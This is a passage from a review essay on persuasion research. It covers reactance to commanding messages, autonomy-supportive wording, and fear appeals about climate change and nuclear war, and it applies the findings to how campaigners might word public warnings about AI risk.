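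Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel, each on a scale from 0 to 4. To measure counter-arguing, they had people write down what they had been thinking as they read. Research assistants divided these notes into separate thoughts, removed feelings and anything off the subject, and counted the negative thoughts that remained. This method is slow, and some thoughts are hard to classify ("Is this claim true?" could come from a hostile reader or a curious one). Many researchers now use ratings instead. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, people rated statements such as "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable."

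Anger and negative thoughts can have causes other than a threat to freedom, including bad grammar, so researchers also ask people whether they felt that threat, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to pressure me." Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested the order of events with 955 people and found that threat leading to reactance explained their data better than the alternatives.

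The questions about freedom would be especially important in a study of AI warnings, because readers can get angry or argue back without feeling that their freedom is threatened. A reader may be angry at AI companies, which is probably what the writer wanted, or may argue with the warning because they suspect a trick. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception and reluctance to change as motives for resistance alongside threats to freedom. Gentler wording does little to persuade a reader who thinks the facts are wrong.

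### What commanding language costs

Researchers have studied commanding language more than any other cause of reactance. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results mostly agreed with the theory but varied a good deal between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the commanding messages in those studies used "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader had no choice, while the milder ones used words like "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so a writer can't fix a commanding message just by deleting a few exclamation marks.

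*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), another meta-analysis, covers 33 studies and reports correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Commanding language increased reactance (r = .20, or about d = 0.41). People who were angrier at a message were less persuaded by it (r = −.23), as were people with more negative thoughts about it (r = −.18).

Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much commanding language reduces persuasion through reactance: .20 times about −.20 is −.04, or d = −0.08. That is less than a third the size of the average gain from a fear appeal, 0.29. Even this may overstate the effect, because it assumes that reactance reduces persuasion. People who already disagreed with the advice may simply have been more annoyed to read it.

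Commands do have the advantage of being clear. Reynolds-Tylus notes that people understand explicit messages more easily and sometimes appreciate their frankness. A reader of "you might perhaps consider making your views known" may not realise that the writer wants them to phone. But a message can be explicit without giving orders, as in "The vote is on Thursday, and you can reach your senator's office until five."

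### Frightening facts and bossy wording

A message can be frightening without being commanding, or commanding without being frightening. Here is an invented AI warning that is both:

> Stop looking away. AI companies are building systems that can act on their own for days, and researchers have no reliable way to check what these systems will do outside the laboratory. Some researchers think a failure could kill everyone. A Senate bill would require independent testing before release, and you must call your senator about it this week. Senators' offices count the calls, so you have no excuse not to call.

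The same facts can leave the choice to the reader:

> AI companies are building systems that can act on their own for days, and researchers can't reliably check what these systems will do outside the lab. Some researchers think a failure could kill everyone. A Senate bill would require independent testing before release. If you want it to pass, you could call your senator about it this week. Senators' offices count each call. Whether you call is up to you.

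The rewritten message still says everyone could die, so it may be just as frightening. Keeping the orders and cutting the sentence about everyone dying would instead make the message less frightening but just as bossy. A reader who can't bear the fear may stop reading and think about something else, which is defensive avoidance. A reader who resents the orders is more likely to get angry with the writer. Both may end up denying the danger, so the two reactions can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

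Experiments on framing support the distinction. A loss-framed message describes what happens to people who ignore the advice, while a gain-framed one describes the benefits of following it. Reynolds-Tylus cites research finding that loss frames arouse more fear, but *Message effects on psychological reactance* found almost no difference in reactance between the two frames (r = −.02).

Two experiments on climate messages varied pressure more directly. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2023), in *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, gave 623 people an article about transport that asked either for individuals to change how they travel or for changes in policy. People who read the requests to individuals felt their freedom was more threatened, argued back more and supported the recommendations less than those who read the policy requests. Controlling language also made people feel their freedom was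 more threatened. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2024), in *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, then varied how threatening the message was. The more threatening version raised fear, and asking individuals to change again raised reactance. Making the message more threatening did not significantly alter how people responded to the two kinds of request.

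Other studies show that the separation is incomplete. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* found that pictures of disasters increased the perceived threat to freedom even when viewers took them for photographs. Highly certain wording can do the same, even in a message that gives no orders. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* found that people showed more reactance when a message stated the link between alcohol and cancer with more certainty, and this reactance cancelled part of the message's effect on how risky they thought drinking was. People may value the freedom to make up their own minds about a danger as well as the freedom to decide what to do about it.

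### Telling people that the choice is theirs

The simplest remedy is to end the message with a restoration postscript, such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus describes three tests. Students who read a message about exercise perceived less threat to their freedom when it ended with a postscript. In a recycling experiment, a postscript helped only when the message was strongly worded. In radio advertisements for organ donation, it had no effect. Listeners may hardly have noticed the radio postscript, which had fewer than ten words, while the ones that worked had more than fifty.

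Researchers have also tested the idea in face-to-face requests. In the "but you are free" technique, someone makes a request, such as asking a stranger for bus fare, and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies with about 22,000 people. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the phrase doubled the chance that people would say yes. VICE's *Get What You Want from People* went further and said it might make most other techniques unnecessary.

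That enthusiasm now looks premature. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and at first found an average effect of 0.44 (measured as Hedges's g, which is nearly the same as d). But they judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that only about 6% of such experiments should reach statistical significance, barely more than the 5% expected by chance alone.

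The seven careful studies don't rule out a useful effect, but the phrase can't be relied on to double the response. It also worked better face to face than in other settings, so it may suit door-to-door canvassing more than leaflets. It adds only one sentence to a message, and nothing in these results suggests that it does harm.

### Options, reasons and acknowledged objections

Offering real options may be better than announcing that the reader has a choice. Shen gave students messages about skin cancer that recommended either one precaution or a choice of two. Those with a choice perceived less threat to their freedom and felt less reactance, especially when the message used controlling language. Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues later listed five ways to save energy or water and told people either to do all five or to choose the ones that suited them. Having a choice reduced reactance here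 too, though perhaps partly because the people without one were asked to do more. An AI campaign could ask readers to call, write or come to a meeting, whichever they prefer.

The evidence on giving reasons is less direct. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* examined deliberately odd requests, such as asking a passer-by for 37 cents instead of spare change. Across 17 comparisons, people agreed to odd requests more often than ordinary ones (r = .27), and the advantage was clear when the person asking gave a reason. But the reason came with an odd request, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasons alone. The requests also involved small sums of money, not opinions about a technology.

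One way to acknowledge objections is to warn readers that they may feel pressured by what follows. An experiment in 2015 found that this reduced reactance. Two years later, some of the same researchers failed to replicate the result in one study and found in another that the warning worked only with mild messages, although writers would most want it for forceful ones.

Another way is to present the case against the warning. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes an informal survey of Americans about arguments for AI risk, run by Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises the results from about 570 people. When counterarguments appeared beside the arguments, people lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments,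 they were slightly more likely to raise them. Presenting the other side fairly can therefore make a warning less persuasive, at least briefly. But listing objections is different from answering them, as in "One call may seem pointless, but senators' offices count them", which acknowledges a doubt and then gives a reason to call anyway.

Stories also reduce reactance. In one experiment, students watched a television drama or a factual programme about an unplanned teenage pregnancy, and those who saw the drama were less aware that anyone was trying to persuade them. Students who were more aware of this felt more reactance, and those who felt more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, both immediately and two weeks later. However, stories work partly by hiding the attempt to persuade, which is almost the opposite of telling readers openly what you want and leaving the decision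 to them. Whether writers owe readers that openness is a moral question that these experiments can't settle.

### Conviction and pressure

Reactance theory explains why people resist pressure, while self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, deals more with why people do what they are asked. It distinguishes autonomous motivation, in which people act because they think the action is worthwhile, from controlled motivation, in which they act to avoid guilt, punishment or disapproval. Two people may call a senator about AI, one because she wants independent testing and the other because his friends would think badly of him if he didn't. The theory predicts that she is more likely to call again next year.

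An autonomy-supportive message is meant to convince people by giving reasons, acknowledging what makes the request hard and leaving the choice to them. A controlling message relies on demands and shame. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Oregon ran a campaign with the slogan "Don't accidentally kill someone." New Zealand's advice tended to include a reason, for example that washing and drying your hands kills the virus.

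Both examples come from Legate and colleagues (2022), *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the largest test of the theory's advice on messages about a danger. Between April and September 2020, they randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read an autonomy-supportive article about social distancing, a controlling article with comparable information, or nothing. Everyone then answered questions about their motives, intentions and how defiant they felt, such as whether the recommendations made them want to do "exactly the opposite".

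| Average answer | Controlling message | No message | Autonomy-supportive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiance (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Controlled motivation (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Autonomous motivation (1 to 7) | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.09 |
| Intention to keep distance next week (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |
| Weeks of distancing intended, out of 24 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |

With so many participants, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, so Legate and colleagues decided in advance to ignore any effect that might be smaller than d = 0.05. Two predicted effects met this standard. The autonomy-supportive message produced less defiance than the controlling one (about d = 0.13), and the controlling message produced more controlled motivation than no message (about d = 0.19). Autonomous motivation hardly differed between the two messages, and neither message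 changed intentions for the next week or the next six months.

People who read the controlling message were no more defiant than people who read nothing, so it did not backfire. The benefit came from the supportive message, which reduced defiance. The supportive message still put some pressure on its readers, who reported almost as much controlled motivation as readers of the controlling message. However, people who read nothing answered slightly different questions, because theirs could not mention an article.

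The null result on intentions is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. Most participants already kept their distance and felt little defiance, which left little room for change, and they had been reading advice about the virus for months. Legate and colleagues separately analyzed the 1,981 people who took part within a month of their country's restrictions. In this group, the gap in defiance between the two messages was much larger (about d = 0.44), and the controlling message did raise defiance compared with reading no message (about d = 0.26), but intentions still did not differ.

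People's existing motives were much more closely related to their plans. People with more autonomous motivation intended to keep their distance more over the next six months (r = .47), while those with more controlled motivation intended to do so slightly less (r = −.10). These are correlations, so people may have decided to stay at home first and found convincing reasons afterwards. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone stayed at home. The supportive article combined reasons, sympathy and choice, so it is unclear which of these reduced defiance.

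The experiment supports a limited claim for campaigners, that respectful wording makes people slightly less resentful without reducing their intentions to act. Two minutes of reading did not replace feelings of pressure with conviction. Some researchers argue that controlling messages are needed to get quick compliance. Legate and colleagues answer that such compliance fades, which matters more for a campaign that needs supporters for years than for one that needs calls before tomorrow's vote.

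### Message fatigue and political ideology

Message fatigue is weariness from hearing about the same subject repeatedly. *Unintended Effects of Risk Communication* surveyed 507 Italian adults about health messages and found that people with more fatigue also reported more reactance, partly because they trusted the government's health information less. A single survey can't show whether the fatigue or the distrust came first. People who never trusted the government may have tired of its messages sooner.

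Bigsby and Morrow (2022), in *Health Messaging During a Pandemic*, ran an experiment about a year into the pandemic, when most Americans probably already knew a lot about the virus. They gave 224 people one of eight messages, which varied in whether they described the threat, said that precautions work and said that precautions are easy. Including these statements didn't change how threatening people thought COVID-19 was or how effective they thought masks and handwashing were. The result fits the idea that repeating a familiar danger does little, though with about 28 people per message, the experiment could have missed small effects.

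People who felt more afraid or who generally dislike rules perceived a greater threat to their freedom. Those who perceived a greater threat tended to have more anger and negative thoughts, which were associated with weaker intentions to wear a mask or wash their hands. Because the wording made no difference, Bigsby and Morrow suspect people may have reacted the same way to any message about COVID-19. If so, a campaigner facing a tired audience would do better to find something new to say than to soften the old message.

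Conservatives in this experiment intended to take fewer precautions than liberals, but they were no more afraid, felt no greater threat to their freedom and showed no more reactance. Bigsby and Morrow suggest that they may instead have followed conservative leaders who doubted the danger. By contrast, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, conclude that telling people that scientists agree about climate change may provoke reactance among conservatives. Their meta-analysis found no evidence of backfire, however, so people can be annoyed by a message without moving away from its position.

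AI may be less partisan than masks were, since Democrats and Republicans in the 2023 YouGov poll were about equally likely to see AI as an eventual threat to humanity. That could change if people come to see AI safety laws as one party's project. Unlike most messages tested in laboratories, AI warnings also have opponents who argue against them. Vaccine campaigns, too, had to compete with people working to undermine them, as Dillard notes in Social Science Space's *COVID Suggests that Fear Itself Not Sufficient for Health Messaging* (2022).

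### Reactance to warnings about AI

No published study appears to have measured reactance to warnings about AI. The closest studies concern reactance to AI itself. Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people about the AI applications they used (*How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*). Those who thought the applications acted more on their own also felt a greater threat to their freedom. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examined how people in the United States and Britain respond when a political campaign uses AI to contact them. Americans who considered AI riskier were especially likely to feel that such contact threatened their freedom. The study did not find this pattern in Britain.

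These results suggest that reactance could sometimes help people who warn about AI. If readers feel that companies are imposing AI on them, a warning may seem to defend their freedom, and they will direct their anger at the companies. A writer who then orders them to call a senator gives them a second source of pressure to resent. Campaigners who illustrate their warnings with AI-generated pictures run a similar risk. In the study of climate disaster images, the increase in perceived threat to freedom was about twice as large when viewers suspected that AI had made the picture or saw a label saying so.

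How much reactance an AI warning provokes depends largely on what it asks for. In Bilfinger's experiments, policy appeals, which resemble a request to support mandatory AI testing, aroused less reactance than appeals to individuals, which resemble a request to stop using chatbots. According to *When communication meets reactance*, a University of Hamburg blog post, individual appeals in Bilfinger's research also lowered people's opinion of the scientists and activists who made them. Many Americans now use AI at work or for advice, so telling them to give it up threatens a freedom they have, and AI developers have even more to lose. Researchers who test AI warnings could include Dillard and Shen's four questions about threats to freedom in their surveys to find out how these groups respond.

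## Frightening messages about climate change and nuclear war

Climate change and nuclear war resemble AI more closely than smoking does, because people can't protect themselves by changing only their own behavior. Someone who gives up flying gets almost no protection from climate change, which depends on what billions of other people do. Nobody in 1983 could protect their town from a nuclear war. The main remedies for both are laws and treaties.

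### Collective efficacy

People who are sure they can write to a senator about carbon emissions may still not bother, because they doubt that enough others will write or that the senator would give way if they did. They have self-efficacy but lack collective efficacy, or confidence in what people can achieve together, so telling them that letters are easy to write won't help much. Even people who believe the group can succeed may leave the work to others, since they would enjoy a stable climate whether or not they helped.

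Far more people believe in climate change than do anything political about it. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism. The obstacles it lists include doubt that one person's actions matter and paralysis caused by fear. If Witte's model is right, a frightening message about a shared danger will usually fail unless it also raises collective efficacy, because most people start with little of it.

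### Early studies of dread and hope

Many climate communicators came to distrust fear after "Fear Won't Do It", a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole. The researchers asked small groups of people in Britain about pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening pictures got people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also tended to make people feel they could do nothing about it. People felt more involved when the images related to their own lives. The studies are good evidence of how people talk about frightening pictures, but the researchers did not measure what anyone did afterwards.

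In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire messages can make people doubt climate change. Many people believe that the world is basically just, and a catastrophe that kills innocent children contradicts this. They can resolve the contradiction by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real. In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among those who read the dire ending, students who believed more strongly in a just world were more sceptical. In the second experiment, 45 adults unscrambled sentences that suggested the world is either just or unjust, then watched frightening climate videos. Those who had unscrambled the "just" sentences ended up more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions.

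These samples are very small for a finding that depends on differences between types of people. The first experiment also changed both how dire the article was and whether it offered solutions. Its result could mean that frightening messages need to offer solutions to work, which fear-appeal researchers already thought.

Hopeful messages can fail too. In 2016, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested one that described recent progress in slowing the growth of carbon emissions. They thought it might make people feel more able to solve the problem, but it didn't. Compared with a pessimistic message, it made people feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to cut emissions.

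That result is evidence against reassurance more than against hope in general. "AI companies have already made their systems much safer" is hopeful, but it implies that the problem is shrinking without readers' help, so it should not raise collective efficacy. "Voters in two states got testing laws passed by calling their legislators" (an invented example) is also hopeful, and it should raise collective efficacy because readers learn that people like them have succeeded.

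### One frightening message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on these questions, which tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The team selected the 11 from 36 proposals submitted by researchers around the world. Each participant received one of the 11 or, in the control group, a passage from *Great Expectations*.

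One of the 11 aimed to induce negative emotions. Before and after reading a "doom and gloom" text with pictures, participants rated how scared, helpless, angry or hopeful climate change made them feel. The text, which resembled the bleakest warnings about AI, told readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", even within a young adult's lifetime.

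Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a dull task to get real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Every completed page paid for one tree, up to eight.

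| Outcome | Average across countries | Best result among the 11 | Negative-emotion message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | 85.7 | +2.3, from making climate change feel close | No fall on average |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | 72.2 | +2.6, from writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low or moderate belief |
| Willingness to share | 56.9% | +12.1%, from the negative-emotion message | The best result, with a rise even among sceptics |
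| Trees planted (0 to 8) | 5.2 | None did better than the control passage | Fewer trees |

Doom and gloom increased sharing more than any other intervention but reduced tree planting, so a campaigner who looked at only one of these outcomes could misjudge its effects. The average results for belief don't support the idea that dire messages generally make people doubt the danger. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not compare participants by belief in a just world, so the results don't test Feinberg and Willer's narrower claim about people who hold that belief.

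The fall in policy support among doubters is a backfire in the strict sense. It appeared among people whose belief in climate change before the message was below about 65 on the 100-point scale, which includes both firm sceptics and the moderately convinced. This finding is less certain than the overall results because the researchers did not measure belief beforehand and had to estimate it from answers people gave after the message. These people were also a minority, since average belief was 85.7. But a legislator's undecided voters are often in that minority, and a campaign that frightens its supporters into sharing more posts could lose some of those voters.

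The sharing result also has limits. Participants only said whether they would share something, and the item was a mild tip about diet, not the frightening text. This analysis also excluded the third of the sample who didn't use social media.

In *When Fear Backfires*, Cheung-Blunden and Zhou (2025) concluded that emotionality reduces the online sharing of threatening messages, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. Their second study also found a mismatch between people's intentions to share and their behaviour. The two conclusions could both be true, since alarmed people may say they will pass on a calm and useful fact, yet be reluctant to send their friends something upsetting.

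### Whether fear made people do less

The drop in tree planting has become a standard argument against frightening messages because planting was the only outcome that took real effort. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention that the message may have made people fatalistic, so that planting a tree seemed pointless compared with the threats they had just read about. But they also found that the four messages that reduced planting took the longest to complete, so people who had already spent several minutes on the survey may have wanted to finish. When the team adjusted for time, five other messages appeared to increase planting, but the negative-emotion message did not.

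In a follow-up study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave the same 11 messages to people in six countries and analysed data from 3,055 participants. In each round, participants chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds to earn a larger donation. Resting took as long as working, so unlike in the earlier study, nobody could finish sooner by doing less. Half of the rounds benefited a climate charity and half a charity that feeds people.

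In the control group, people worked more often for the food charity than for the climate. The negative-emotion message removed this gap, raising the share of rounds in which people worked for the climate, relative to food, by about 3 percentage points. The effect was not significant on the study's other measure, which used a mathematical model to estimate how much each person discounted a donation because of the effort it required. The comparison also doesn't show whether frightened people worked more often for the climate or less often for the food charity.

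Cutler and colleagues excluded about half of the people who reached the task, mostly for missing too many rounds or misunderstanding the instructions. They suggest that inattentive participants may explain part of the earlier drop in tree planting. Together, the two experiments give little reason to think that a frightening message makes attentive people do less, and only weak evidence that it makes them do more.

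Before seeing the American data, behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how each message would affect tree planting. Neither the scientists nor the public were more accurate than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

### Imagining a bad future

Frightening people worked better in an experiment where they imagined the danger themselves. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to none. In the exercise that most increased intentions to act, people imagined and wrote about living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It increased their fear, anger and sense of risk, and their intentions both to change personal habits and to take part in collective actions such as volunteering. Imagining a good future brought about by climate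 action did not significantly raise intentions.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of appealing to fear about a shared danger, but it fits poorly with theories of efficacy. The exercise did not make people think that climate actions would achieve more if many people took them. Facts about how much each action reduces emissions did change that belief, but not people's intentions. However, those facts only described what would happen if others joined in, and gave people no reason to expect that others would.

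These results all concern what people said they intended to do. The comparison group also answered the questions without writing anything first, so people who had just written about a ruined future may have felt they ought to sound willing to act.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong action and one after weak action. Some parents read a plain report, some read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger in 2050, and others read AI-written letters in the voice of their own child as an adult, using the child's name and age. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters in the child's voice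 did no better than those in the stranger's.

The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. Perhaps a vivid account of a world that solved the problem reminds readers how far away that world is. The letters did not make parents more afraid, so the experiment is better evidence about vividness and empathy than about fear.

The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios. Of these, 659 read the report but only 515 and 480 read the letters, so more people probably gave up on the letters. Those who continued may have been more interested in the subject, which would tend to make the letters look more effective. Even so, the letters showed no clear effect on policy support or giving.

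### Telling people that groups have succeeded

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) measured political action more directly. They tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, who could then sign a petition, donate money or write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative. They also asked about commitments such as attending a march. The message that most increased public and political advocacy described how the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, had helped get climate policies into an American law, and told readers that taking part would make them happier. It raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30) and political advocacy by 6 (d = 0.16).

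These are good results for a short message, and they support the idea that people need to hear that collective action works. But the message combined this idea with a promise of happiness and friendship, which may explain some of the effect. It also worked best among Democrats, who are more likely to see a Sunrise Movement victory as good news.

Another message paired frightening predictions with possible solutions and an argument about injustice. Research on fear appeals recommends something close to this combination, but the message ranked no higher than third on any of the four outcomes that Goldwert and colleagues compared. The main rival to the collective-efficacy message was about protecting America's "sacred" landscapes from pollution "before it is too late", and it had positive effects even among Republicans. Since that message also involved loss and urgency, the experiment doesn't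 show that campaigners should leave out the danger. But it suggests that once people know about a danger, evidence that others have made progress against it may be more useful than further detail about how bad it could get.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". People who want a frightening film about AI often mention *The Day After* as a model.

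Several research teams questioned people before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, and most found less change than commentators had expected. William Adams and colleagues ran national telephone surveys and found that opinions about nuclear policy had hardly changed. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found modest effects, some of which seemed to come from the news coverage and conversations around the film. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers were more likely to say they would act to prevent nuclear war.

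None of these studies could randomly assign people to watch the film at home. Viewers chose to watch, and other events also affected the survey results. In the same week, American missiles began to arrive in West Germany and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. Most Americans also already dreaded nuclear war and favoured arms control, which may have limited how much the film could change their opinions.

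In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that the film changed opinion and policy, but argue that this doesn't show that extinction warnings about AI can work. In their view, the film succeeded because its audience could relate it to their own lives. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and millions of people still remembered the bombing of Europe and Asia in the Second World War, whereas nobody has comparable memories of losing control of an AI system.

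Trippenbach and colleagues offer no data for this explanation, and it fits the American audience poorly. Only about a third of Americans in 1983 were 43 or older, which would have made them at least five when the war ended. Apart from veterans and immigrants, few of them had seen a bombed city. Some of the studies that found effects surveyed college students, who could not remember the war at all. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention that children learn about Hiroshima at school, but people can gain that kind of knowledge about a new danger too. A better test would compare how much older and younger viewers changed.

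A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Americans over 30 could remember the Cuban missile crisis, and nuclear weapons had been in the news all their lives, so the film did not have to persuade anyone that the weapons existed or could kill everyone. A film about AI would first have to persuade viewers that such a danger is possible.

The film also reached an audience that had already begun to mobilise. In June 1982, the year before the film aired, up to a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. That November, voters in eight of nine states approved measures calling for a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop adding to their arsenals. People whom the film frightened therefore had a movement to join, with a simple demand. The film may have had its greatest influence on Reagan, who saw it in 1983 and signed a treaty in 1987 that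 eliminated a whole class of missiles, although nobody can say how much the film contributed to that decision.

### Fear and activism in the 1980s

Psychologists at the time wanted to know why so many people feared nuclear war but so few did anything about it. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared anti-nuclear activists with survivalists, who were preparing to live through a war, and with the general public. Both the activists and the survivalists took the danger seriously. The activists thought citizens could prevent a war, while the survivalists thought war was likely but that they could survive it. Each group acted on its beliefs about what it could achieve, so a warning that only raises fear could lead people to prepare for a war as easily as to try to prevent one.

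Susan Fiske reviewed this research in 1987 and described the typical American as someone who rarely thought about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Activists worried about it more and felt more able to influence politics. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the public's lack of feeling "psychic numbing", a form of defensive avoidance. But people may also have had little reason to dwell on something they thought they couldn't change.

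These studies compared people at one time, so they can't show that efficacy turned worried people into activists. Activism itself probably makes people feel more powerful, as they join a movement, meet other members and win a local vote. Activists were more worried than most people, which is evidence against the idea that fear and activism are opposites.

Fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, differs from worry. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. Three-quarters said that the future was frightening, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey can't show how many had given up, or whether warnings had convinced them. Similarly, a campaigner who finds that people agree with "AI will probably kill us all" can't tell from that answer whether they are ready to act or have stopped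 trying.

### Does worry about one danger crowd out another?

If people can only worry about so much, frightening them about AI might make them care less about climate change or nuclear war. The psychologist Elke Weber and others call this limit the "finite pool of worry". Early evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who became less worried about political risks as they became more worried about the climate, even though those political risks had not shrunk.

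The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British adults in 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that people who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate, but that public discussion of climate change fell as attention shifted to the virus. They concluded that attention is limited but found little evidence that worry is.

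This fits the difference between concern and salience. Someone can be very worried about AI, the climate and the cost of living at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a pollster may ask for only two top issues. A successful AI campaign is therefore unlikely to make people less worried about other dangers, but it may take time and coverage away from those dangers. The same reasoning applies to the dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from present AI harms.

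### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate campaigners can point to floods that have already happened, and anti-nuclear campaigners could show photographs of Hiroshima. No loss of control over AI has caused mass death, so warnings about one have to rely on argument or fiction. Climate campaigners can also tell people that 99% of climate scientists agree on the cause of climate change, as one of the 11 messages in the 63-country test did. AI researchers disagree about how likely extinction is, so campaigners can't honestly claim a similar consensus about AI.

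The remedies differ as well. Each tonne of carbon left in the ground slightly reduces warming, so small successes help even if the larger campaign fails. Preventing a loss of control over AI may be closer to all or nothing, since one badly controlled system could undo everyone else's precautions. AI is more like nuclear war in this respect, but the freeze movement could ask countries to stop building weapons that satellites and inspectors can count. People agree less about what an AI treaty should limit, and software is harder to count than missiles. A message that promises success through collective action on AI therefore has less precedent to draw on.

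A single message about AI could move opinions further, in either direction, than the climate experiments suggest, because opinions about AI are newer and less partisan. In the 63-country test, average belief in climate change was so high that no message could raise it much, and Americans have been dividing along political lines over the issue for decades.

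## Experiments on the tone and arguments of AI warnings

Researchers have tested far fewer warnings about AI than about disease or climate change. Many of the tests are small, and people worried about AI ran several of them. Most of the tests vary how frightening or hopeful a message is, what argument it makes, or how closely it connects the danger to the reader's life. Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) instead address which danger to warn about.

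### One sentence or a whole article

In 2021, Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues published an early test of a short warning. In a nationally representative online survey, some Americans read one sentence about the dangers of AI, including that it could mean the end of humanity. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read that AI could make life safer and better. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference on their own.

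A full article can do more. In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Of these, 1,330 read nothing else, 829 read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and 877 read one of similar length on its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, one promised teaching tailored to each student and the other warned that students might no longer learn to write. The results, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, show how far each article moved people's answers from those of the control group:

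| Question (answers from 1 to 7) | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

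The risks article changed beliefs about AI at least twice as much as the benefits article did, but it had a much smaller effect on support for regulation. Estimated from the published p-values, that effect was about d = 0.12, compared with about 0.38 for the question on benefits and risks. (The paper gives identical figures for a question on support for developing AI, which may be a copying error.) Some participants may already have supported regulation so strongly that they had little room to move up the scale.

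People who read about AI's benefits thought regulation was as important as the control group did. This should reassure campaigners who worry that admitting AI's benefits will reduce support for a law. However, an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment found that positive messages lowered support for regulation.

The risks article also made its readers more inclined to say that science creates new problems than that it overcomes old ones. Palm's team describes this as lower trust in science, although someone can believe that science creates problems and still trust scientists.

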